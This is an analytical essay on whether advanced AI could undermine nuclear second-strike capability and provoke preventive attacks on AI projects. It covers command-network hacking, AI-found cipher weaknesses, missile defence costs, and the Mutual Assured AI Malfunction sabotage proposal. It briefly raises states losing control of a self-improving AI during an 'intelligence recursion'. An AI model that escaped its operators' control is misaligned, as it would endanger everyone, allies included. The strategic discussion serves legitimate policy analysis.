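### Disabling command and communications

An attacker could stop the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites an estimate that the American nuclear command network has 204 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts, blind early-warning satellites or hack the links between them. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible of these and the hardest to assess.

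The defender's main reply is to have many different channels, some using old technology or none. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Fearon would also "air-gap" the systems more thoroughly, cutting every connection to outside networks. Goldstein and Salib observe that the weapons are primitive and not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. An attacker also cannot test its malware on the real network without seeming to start a war, so it has to practise on a model of a system it only partly knows.

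Even a completely successful cyberattack on nuclear communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that the country has been destroyed, and which may contain an order to fire. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, by most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff. Fearon adds that a cyberattack would disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Winter-Levy agrees that a cyberattack would mainly give the attacker time to do so.

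Fearon concedes that he is "not sure what could be done" if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the network, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most pressing problems.

### Encryption after December 2026

Some orders, such as those to submarines, have to travel by radio, and Fearon expects strong encryption to help protect them. That protection has since become less certain. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

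Three days earlier the American signals intelligence agency, NSA (2026), had told operators of national security systems to move faster to the newer methods. Those systems include military command networks, but neither announcement mentioned nuclear weapons, and outsiders do not know which ciphers the nuclear links use.

Breaking a cipher would not by itself stop a launch order, and an attacker can jam a signal or destroy a transmitter whether or not the message is encrypted. A broken cipher would be more useful for reading messages that reveal where forces are, forging an order to stand down, or passing off malicious software as a genuine update. The false update may be the hardest to guard against because, according to the NSA, the algorithms that devices use to check their software are difficult to replace. Replacing them will require new hardware in some equipment.

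Newer ciphers may also be vulnerable. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though it affected no working system. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was about the best time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already changing its ciphers, unless AI defeats all the hard problems that ciphers rely on. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness now depends on being able to switch algorithms quickly rather than on trusting any one of them.

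As a fallback that does not depend on hard mathematics, Fearon suggests combining encryption with printed tables of random codes, which the sender and receiver share in advance. If a valid order must contain a ten-digit number from a particular line of the table, even an AI that had broken every cipher would have one chance in ten billion of guessing it, because random digits have no pattern to discover. The table can also supply random digits for scrambling the message. If nobody uses the same digits twice, no amount of computing power will recover the text.

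A spy could still copy the table or an officer could sell it, and it offers no protection against jamming. Printed codes also suit short orders much better than the constant stream of data from early-warning satellites. They could protect the order to retaliate but would not help leaders find out they were under attack.

### Intercepting what the defender launches

A missile defence system has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could improve the tracking, help tell warheads from decoys, and design lighter interceptors.

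Current missile defences are very limited. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of a hit. Firing four at one warhead gives a 96% chance of stopping it, if the misses are independent, so 44 interceptors are enough for 11 warheads. A single submarine might launch 200 warheads. Stopping those would take 800 interceptors, and about eight warheads would still get through. Many more would get through if the same decoy diverted all the interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

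Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any decoys. But satellites keep moving, so most are out of range at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors, and that a modern missile with a faster launch would take many times that number.

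A defender that expected its missiles to fail could also deliver the bombs another way. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it was worried about American missile defences. Fearon asks why a state could not smuggle small bombs into an enemy's country, given how many tonnes of drugs get through. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. A superintelligence might be good at catching smugglers, but its owner would have to be confident it had caught them all.

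### What no intelligence could do

Fearon complains that people who can credit AGI with any ability can always claim it would overcome any defence. He finds it more useful to ask what even a superintelligence could not do, and suggests several limits.

The laws of physics are the firmest limit on what AI could do, but they rule out less than one might hope. For example, they prevent AI from sending signals faster than light, but they don't rule out its finding nuclear-armed submarines.

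Randomness is more useful to a defender. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no adversary can know the choice before the order goes out. A submarine captain could pick a route the same way, but this works only while the submarine is hidden, because an adversary that can track it doesn't need to predict its route.

Complexity and missing information also limit prediction. Fearon compares forecasting a war to forecasting next week's lottery numbers, which no computer can do because it cannot get the facts it would need. A disarming first strike would involve thousands of steps, many of which would depend on equipment that might fail and enemy preparations the attacker cannot see. AI could simulate the strike, but the simulation would rest on guesses of unknown accuracy.

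No government can rehearse the destruction of another country's arsenal. An airline can learn how often its engines fail by flying them, but a government has no similar way to learn how often such an attack would fail. Showing with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in a thousand tries takes about 3,000 tries without a failure. Fearon therefore cannot see how AI could give leaders a reliable estimate of their chances of success.

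His point is strongest for the strike as a whole. An attacker could test some parts of it, such as submarine tracking, by following the submarines for years without firing and checking its records when they return to port. But the attacker still could not know what the defender would do differently in a crisis.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, as Fearon reports it. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that AI will never solve sensor fusion for a first strike, which means combining reports from many sensors into one picture of where everything is. He considers the problem computationally intractable, so even the best computer that physics allows could not solve it in time. If three sensors each detect just 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match up their reports. The number grows extremely fast with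 decoys, and defenders can add as many as they like.

A problem can be intractable in general and still have good approximate solutions in practice. Predicting how proteins fold is intractable in some standard simplified models, yet Fearon himself lists it among the problems on which AI has made great advances. But a state searching for an enemy's nuclear weapons faces an opponent that is trying to hide them, and it cannot tolerate an occasional mistake, as biologists can. Winter-Levy would not go as far as Geist. The safer conclusion is that a clever defender can make the search much harder at little cost, not that mathematics guarantees the defender's safety.

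### Whether AI would make a first strike affordable

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, thinks satellites, underwater drones and interceptors could already defeat a second strike without any new physics, and that nobody has tried because enough of them would be far too expensive. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI could then build these systems faster than a rival without such AI could restore its deterrent.

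Pimpale applies Jervis's test of how much a state must spend to offset its rival's spending. He imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, missile defence is too expensive to sustain. If AI lowered the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, the rival would run out of money first. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to achieve this, and that it might put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He also thinks that more accurate missiles would allow much smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Leaders might be less reluctant to order such a strike.

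His own example depends on a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's price. A tenfold fall would bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the rival could regain the cost advantage by adding cheap decoys wherever the interceptors could not tell them from real weapons.

Even a tenfold fall in costs is more than Pimpale's evidence supports. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and 21–22% on administration, legal work and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80%. Pimpale expects some of this to come from cheaper components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost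 only a few thousand.

Research is also largely a one-off expense, so eliminating it would not greatly lower the price of each interceptor in an order for 100,000.

These objections apply to Pimpale's forecast, which assumes AI that does most office work and programming but is not necessarily superintelligent. A superintelligence that could also design and run robot factories might reduce production costs much further, but it would still have to build and test any new weapon, which is slow. Pimpale acknowledges that even infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments.

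### The speed of countermeasures

Pimpale accepts that the ability to retaliate is much easier to maintain than a defence against retaliation. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against an unchanged arsenal, and that how quickly the weaker state responded would depend on politics and organisation. They disagree about whether it could respond in time. Pimpale thinks the state leading in AI would answer each countermeasure faster than the weaker state could produce the next. Fearon thinks the weaker state has so many options, most of them simple, that it would not need to keep up in AI.

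Suppose the leading country needs three years to build its satellites and interceptors, and its rival notices after one year. If the rival can protect itself with nets, decoys and more frequent patrols in 18 months, it will be ready six months before the leading country finishes. If it needs new submarines that take eight years to build, it will be vulnerable for six years. Quick countermeasures therefore matter more to the outcome than advanced ones that take longer to build.

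Lalwani and Winter-Levy take a position between the two. In the 80,000 Hours interview they say deterrence will probably hold if AI improves gradually, because nuclear powers have strong reasons to adapt and an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success. If AI went from below human level to far above it in weeks or months, nuclear powers might not adapt in time, which would open what they call windows of vulnerability. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy became better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise, though never good enough for a disarming first strike.

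They also distinguish advances that rivals can see from those they cannot. No state could secretly fill the ocean with sensors or put 100,000 interceptors in orbit, although it might lie about what its satellites were for. But if AI suddenly became much better at interpreting data the United States already collects, China might not find out. This is the most serious threat to Fearon's position, because a state cannot counter an advance it has not noticed.

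The cryptographic discoveries are a small example. The weaknesses had always existed, and nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI could tell when the companies found them. The companies told the US government, but an intelligence service might have kept the same discovery secret. The companies also brought forward the replacement of their own ciphers from several years away to the first half of 2027. A military might take longer if its equipment needs new hardware.

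Even a government that had a chance to strike without facing nuclear retaliation might not take it. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would believe it. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when no other country had nuclear weapons. That restraint is encouraging, but a rival could hardly rely on it for its security.

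The answer could also differ by country. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a state time, which is valuable only if the state can use it to develop its own AI. On that view, China would probably keep its deterrent. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little AI, and might eventually decline as the Soviet Union did, without losing a war. Small nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm. Fearon's example of North Korea is therefore less reassuring about the future, because the country that best shows what a few nuclear weapons can do might be among the first to lose that benefit.

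Besides being tempted to attack the leader first, states that feared for their deterrents could also protect them in dangerous ways. Goldstein and Salib mention giving more officers the authority to launch and building systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz argues that governments confident in their second strike are less likely to hand such judgments to AI. A government that wrongly believed its submarines had become detectable might hand these judgments to AI needlessly.

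## Why fear of a rival's lead could cause a preventive attack

A government that expects a rival's AI to defeat its nuclear deterrent, or otherwise leave it permanently weaker, might attack while it still can. This would be a preventive attack, intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack is aimed at a rival that seems about to strike. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon. Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack.

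Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote a chapter on attacks on AI projects in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually isn't. Writers on AI often call both "pre-emptive", but an attack on an AI project under construction would nearly always be preventive, because the project is not an imminent threat like an army massing on a border.

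Mueller uses the term "preventive attack" broadly. The targets could be laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves or the people who build them. The methods could include missiles, hacking, sabotage, assassination and threats. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against countries that were developing nuclear weapons.

### The commitment problem

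War destroys things that both sides value. If two governments agree on who would win, they should both prefer to divide whatever is in dispute accordingly, without fighting. Fearon (1995) and the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) explained that they might fight anyway because a state that is becoming stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

Suppose the United States is a year away from superintelligence and China knows it. The US president sincerely promises never to use superintelligence to coerce China. But a later president could break the promise, and by then China would be too weak to do anything about it. Chinese leaders can foresee this, so the promise does little to reassure them now.

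China could have a reason to attack even if it knew exactly what the US president intended, because intentions can change after the balance of power does. This differs from the security dilemma, in which states arm partly because they cannot tell what their rivals intend. The United States could try to compensate China in advance, but it can hand over only a limited amount in a year.

### A simple model

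Two states divide a stake worth 1 each year. If they fight, their strength at the time permanently settles the division. The rising state would win a share *p1* by fighting this year and a larger share *p2* by fighting later. Next year's stake is worth *d* times as much today as this year's, where *d* is the discount factor. If *d* is 0.9, an endless series of yearly stakes is worth 10. The cost of war to the declining state, *c*, is measured in yearly stakes.

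If the declining state fights now, it gets (1 − *p1*) every year, minus the cost of the war:

- value of war = (1 − *p1*) / (1 − *d*) − *c*

If it stays at peace, the most the rising state can offer is the whole of this year's stake. From next year the declining state gets only what its reduced strength would win:

- value of peace = 1 + *d* × (1 − *p2*) / (1 − *d*)

War is worth more than peace when *d* × *p2* − *p1* is greater than (1 − *d*) × *c*.

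Suppose that the two states start out equal, so *p1* is 0.5, and that *d* is 0.9. War now is then worth 5 − *c* to the declining state. If AI will raise the rising state's share to 0.95, peace is worth only 1.45 to the declining state, even if it gets the whole stake this year, so it fights if *c* is below 3.55 years' stakes. If AI will raise the share only to 0.6, peace is worth 4.6, and the declining state fights only if *c* is below 0.4.

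A nuclear war might mean a loss of 50, while all the future stakes together are worth only 10. An attacker who was sure of causing a nuclear war would therefore have no motive to strike, however large the shift. But an attacker might hope that a limited strike would stay limited, and the decision would then depend on the chance of nuclear war. The table shows the largest chance the attacker could accept if the attack did it no other harm.

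| What the attack achieves | Highest cost worth paying | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently prevents a rise from 0.5 to 0.95 | 3.55 | 7.1% |
| Permanently prevents a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| Delays a rise from 0.5 to 0.95 by two years | 0.27 | 0.5% |

The last row is probably the most realistic for an attack on data centres, which the victim can rebuild. The attacker loses 0.5 this year by giving up the offer of the whole stake, then keeps an extra 0.45 in each of the next two years, which is worth 0.77 today. Its net gain is only 0.27. An attack that causes only a short delay therefore gains the attacker little, even when it is right about what is coming, unless it can use the delay to catch up.

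The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that both states know all the numbers, the shift happens in one step, no third country gets involved, and the two states can divide the stake. It also assumes that the stronger state later takes only what it could win by force. It might take more, because its rival would still want to avoid the cost of a later war. In the harshest case the declining state would fight now at any cost below 4, whether the shift was to 0.95 or 0.6, though a cost of 50 would still rule out war. A modest shift is therefore much less dangerous than a large one only if the rising state can be relied on to bargain moderately, which it also cannot credibly promise.

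### Limited attacks between nuclear powers

Nuclear weapons discourage a preventive attack in two ways. The rising state's arsenal makes attacking it more dangerous, and the declining state's arsenal limits how much that state could lose by falling behind. If the rising state's superintelligence could defeat nuclear retaliation, the declining state's arsenal would no longer protect it, but attacking the rising state before it had superintelligence would still risk nuclear retaliation.

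Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a nuclear-armed rival might attack to stop an American superintelligence project. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as those who want the United States to race believe. If so, China and Russia would reasonably see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might judge that a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, by hacking or with conventional or even small nuclear weapons, was less risky than letting the project finish.

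On these assumptions, a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would do, don't know about the project, or think they can win. Katzke and Futerman think the project would be too large to hide, and rivals who didn't understand the stakes would not be racing. The remaining possibility is a close race in which rivals think they can win, which is roughly what the United States and China have now.

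Mueller suggests another reason for China to hold back. It might be content to let American companies get to AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Bombing the laboratories would then be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company, which would make an attack less likely. If American laboratories became secure enough to stop theft, China would have less reason to leave them alone.

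The leading state might also attack to protect its lead. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report on superpowers and AGI, wants the United States to prepare for extreme measures against Chinese AI development, including bombing data centres and attacking them with malware. According to a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes described this as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Planning an attack is very different from recommending one, but a rival that learns of the plans may still feel threatened.

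### What leaders believe

In the model, both states know *p2*, but in reality it is a forecast about a technology that nobody has built. Mueller argues that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. He did not expect AGI before the 2030s, but thought the actual date mattered less for deterrence than the date leaders expected. Even if Fearon is right that AI will never make a disarming first strike reliable, a government that believed otherwise might still attack.

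Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI, in its account of the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This leaves anyone who advises governments with an awkward choice, because officials will prepare badly for AI if they don't understand what it could do, but understanding it may lead them to consider attacking.

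Mueller wants the leading country to avoid overselling AGI's military potential when its rival is already nervous. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because AI companies attract investment by promising dramatic results. He also says that foreign governments trust actions more than words, so an American president who played down AGI while American companies spent enormous sums on it would probably not convince Chinese leaders.

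The reaction to the CNAS report shows that a warning can quickly be taken as a threat. The headline of a Chinese site's article, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), included the words "reckless in the extreme" and said that an American think tank had proposed military strikes on Chinese data centres. The article presented the report as openly discussing extreme measures to keep China from reaching AGI first.

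### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises offer some evidence about the effect of beliefs. In each session, policymakers, researchers and people from industry spend two hours playing advisers to the US president in an imaginary crisis. Girven, writing for RAND, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players a session.

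*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) presents RAND's first published results, which cover six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to get AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that its system has passed a threshold it considers to be AGI, and asks the government for help.

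The players had to judge whether either claim was true, and many wanted the government to get better at making such judgements. They often favoured more investment, looser energy regulation, and giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more about measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. How seriously players took these measures depended on how valuable they thought a first-mover advantage in AGI would be. Those who thought it would be valuable wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

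The players had the same facts but their advice varied with their beliefs, which fits Mueller's argument. But the exercises cannot show whether the beliefs shaped the advice, because people who already favoured a hard line on China may have found it easier to believe in a first-mover advantage. The players were also all advising the American side, so the results are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if China were falling behind.

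### Whether a faster race is safer

The collection by Kreps and colleagues contains opposing views on whether governments should want a faster race. In her chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long "pre-AGI zone" in which nobody knows how capable rival systems are or what their owners intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a quick move to AGI would shorten the pre-AGI zone, provided that governments could follow one another's progress. She also expects AGI to help prevent wars, for example by showing leaders how a rival is likely to interpret a blockade.

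Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, sees speed itself as the danger. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and ways of talking to each other. With AI, the strategic situation could change in weeks or months, and leaders might think they had one last chance to act. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another faster than people can intervene. Haste also leads companies to take risks. By 2025, outside testing of a new model lasted from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

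The bargaining model isolates the effect of a shift in power because both states know everything about each other. If the rising state's chance of winning a war jumps from 0.5 to 0.95 in one year, the declining state has a reason to fight at any cost below 3.55. If the same shift takes 15 years, at three percentage points a year, the rising state can always offer enough to avoid war, even if war costs nothing. Each year it only has to make up for that year's loss of strength, because its rival can still fight the next year from almost the same position. In the first year, 77% of the stake would be enough. A fast shift in power can therefore cause a war even when nothing is ambiguous, which supports Brundage.

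Ambiguity might lead a government to overestimate its rival and attack for no good reason. But Vaynman and Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect uncertainty about the size and durability of a lead to discourage drastic action, since a government that isn't sure it is losing has less reason to take the risk. The Cuban crisis is an odd example of the dangers of ambiguity, because by 1962 both governments knew that the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles. It put shorter-range ones in Cuba partly to catch up.

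Kreps may well be right that a fast, visible race is safer than a slow, secretive one, but a slow, visible race would be safer than either. Most of the measures she recommends for making progress visible, such as tracking computing power and energy use, do not require a fast race. She also concedes that a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides could end up at a disadvantage, and a faster race would increase the temptation to hide.

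The risk of a preventive attack also depends on timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Now that AI is speeding up its own development, a sudden shift, rather than a long and uncertain wait, looks more likely than it did in 2025.

### Three ways to avert an attack

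Mueller sorts the ways to discourage an attack on AI projects into denial, punishment and reassurance. In the model, denial reduces what an attack would achieve, punishment increases the harm the attacker would suffer in return, and reassurance makes peace more valuable.

Denial means intercepting attacks, hiding facilities, strengthening them, or having enough spares that losing a few does not matter. The American AI industry is already hard to cripple because it is so large and varied. More protection would be expensive, and a government has to pay for it whether or not anyone attacks. A determined enemy can also look for weaknesses the defender missed. And denial works only if attackers have something to lose by trying. Poor odds will deter an attacker from launching an expensive missile barrage, but a hacker who risks almost nothing can keep trying.

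The defender could also destroy the enemy's means of attack first. Mueller includes this in the same category, but warns that it could trigger a major war.

Punishment is cheaper for a state that already has powerful armed forces. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI industry may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The threat therefore has to include something else the attacker values. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable after a large missile attack on American infrastructure but not after a minor hack, and nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. Announcing a red line makes a threat clearer but also lets the rival know how far it can go.

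Reassurance addresses the motive for attacking. Mueller uses Japan in 1941 to show what can happen without it. Japan's leaders started a disastrous war because the alternative seemed worse. To reassure China, the United States might let Chinese and American companies exchange technology, open its projects to some inspection, or develop AI jointly with allies who could restrain it. The commitment problem is most troublesome here, because the United States could withdraw all these benefits once it was strong enough. Mueller thinks such arrangements work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour. They would be more credible if the United States still needed something from China, such as manufactured parts. A superintelligence that could replace everything China makes would remove that safeguard.

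The three approaches can conflict. A country cannot protect its data centres as well as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure its rivals, and sharing technology may improve a rival's ability to attack. Backup facilities, which threaten nobody, and the ability to identify an attacker do not have this problem.

### Knowing who did it

Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but sabotage is harder to trace because a failed training run could be the result of tampering or an ordinary bug, and a fire at a power station could be an accident. An attacker that expects to remain unidentified has little reason to fear punishment.

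If the attacker thinks there is a one in five chance that its rival will identify it and retaliate, the threatened punishment has to be five times as severe as for an open attack. To deter an attack worth 3.55 years' stakes to the attacker, the threatened loss would have to be almost 18 years' stakes. But Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. If sabotage could only delay the rival by two years, it would be worth 0.27 years' stakes, and a threatened loss of about 1.4 would be enough to deter it.

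A victim can also blame the wrong country, or mistake an accident for an attack. Both mistakes are more likely if its government already expects sabotage and has little time to investigate. Better ways of tracing attacks would reduce that danger and make it easier to threaten retaliation, and Mueller sees no strategic drawback to them.

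## Sabotage as a deterrent: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If governments are likely to sabotage one another's AI projects anyway, the threat of sabotage might also restrain them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that a state has less reason to try if it expects others to sabotage the attempt. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in retaliation.

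### The proposal

Under MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage any one state's bid for dominance over the rest, but would leave most AI development alone. The main example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without people and each generation designs the next. The state running it might become able to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces if it kept control, and would endanger everyone, including its allies, if it lost control. Promises of good behaviour would not reassure rivals, because of the commitment problem.

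The threatened sabotage escalates in stages. It starts with covert operations that spoil training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on data centres and their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state would start with the mildest measures to show its alarm and give its rival a chance to stop. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, recalls a related 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Unlike that moratorium, MAIM does not need a treaty, at least to begin with.

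Hendrycks and his co-authors claim both that MAIM already describes the world and that governments should make it more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) support the first claim in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, by pointing out how vulnerable AI projects are. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research. Hendrycks and Khoja add that spies and military hackers need little excuse to prepare, since disrupting rivals' technology is part of their job.

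These facts show that states could sabotage one another's projects, but not that fear of sabotage is restraining anyone, which MAIM also requires.

To make the standoff more stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments tell one another which projects would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and carrying out inspections that could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

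MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and the most capable models away from terrorists and other dangerous groups, much as governments control nuclear materials. Competitiveness means building up a country's economic and military strength in AI, for example by making more chips at home. Nonproliferation helps MAIM by limiting how many projects a government has to watch, but the two also conflict, because a laboratory secure enough to stop every thief would also be hard for a foreign government to monitor or sabotage. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who favours MAIM should therefore not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of security. Laboratories would need security that stops terrorists but not the Chinese or American intelligence services.

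### Comparison with mutual assured destruction

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| **What is under threat** | A country's people and cities | An AI project, and other targets if attacks on the project fail |
| **When a state carries out the threat** | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| **How visible the trigger is** | Satellites and radar can see missiles coming | Dangerous research may look like ordinary research |
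| **Whether the punished state can rebuild** | Not for decades, if ever | Probably, within months or years |

The most important difference is the timing of the attack. Peace under MAD lasts as long as both sides do nothing, whereas MAIM requires a state that sees a dangerous project to attack first. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when stability came from neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM works this way but reject the objection. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say that it depends neither on retaliation nor on the victim knowing who attacked.

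*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a formula that makes the contrast clearer. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than *V*\*:

- *V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the harm from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is a loss the attacker suffers either way. Suppose *D* is 50 and *I* is 1. If the strike has a 90% chance of working, the prize has to be worth about 7 to justify it. If the chance is 10%, the prize has to be worth 460, so a secure arsenal makes it safe for both sides to wait. In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting is dangerous because a state that loses the race cannot hit back, and it suffers along with the winner if the winner loses control of its AI. MAIM is meant to solve this problem by making the threat earlier, while the state that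 is behind can still do some damage.

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that after a successful attack, a state can replace the data centre or move its training elsewhere, so its rivals would have to keep watching and perhaps keep attacking. But MAIM is less ambitious than MAD, since Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold only for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

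They find most comparisons with MAD unhelpful, and it is true that a deterrent can work without resembling nuclear deterrence. But MAIM then needs an argument of its own, which has five premises:

1. Rivals can see a dangerous project in time to act.
2. They agree, at least roughly, on the line that nobody may cross.
3. Sabotage works.
4. Retaliation for sabotage stays limited.
5. Leaders believe all this, and know that their rivals believe it too.

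### Seeing a project in time

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that China and the United States can watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but they are an unreliable guide to how close a project is to superintelligence. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some of them at several sites. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but their laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. Each government would also have reason to spread false information to seem further behind than it was.

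A government might miss a rival's breakthrough and lose its only chance to respond, or misread a rival's activity and attack for no reason. Arnold imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling chips and concluding that it is about to pull ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

Governments come close to acting on mistakes like this. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report that spring. It falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, which led American forces to hastily prepare to intercept the ship. It is much harder to check what a foreign data centre is computing than to search a ship's hold.

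Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also cite forecasts that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. They are right that the danger comes from poor visibility, but a doctrine of attacking when a rival gets too close makes governments rely more on judging how close it is. If they judge poorly, MAIM could make a mistaken attack more likely.

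### Agreeing on the line

A state draws a red line when it says that a particular action will provoke a response. Abecassis thinks a red line is effective only if nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing it, others can tell when someone has crossed it, and the state can explain where it is.

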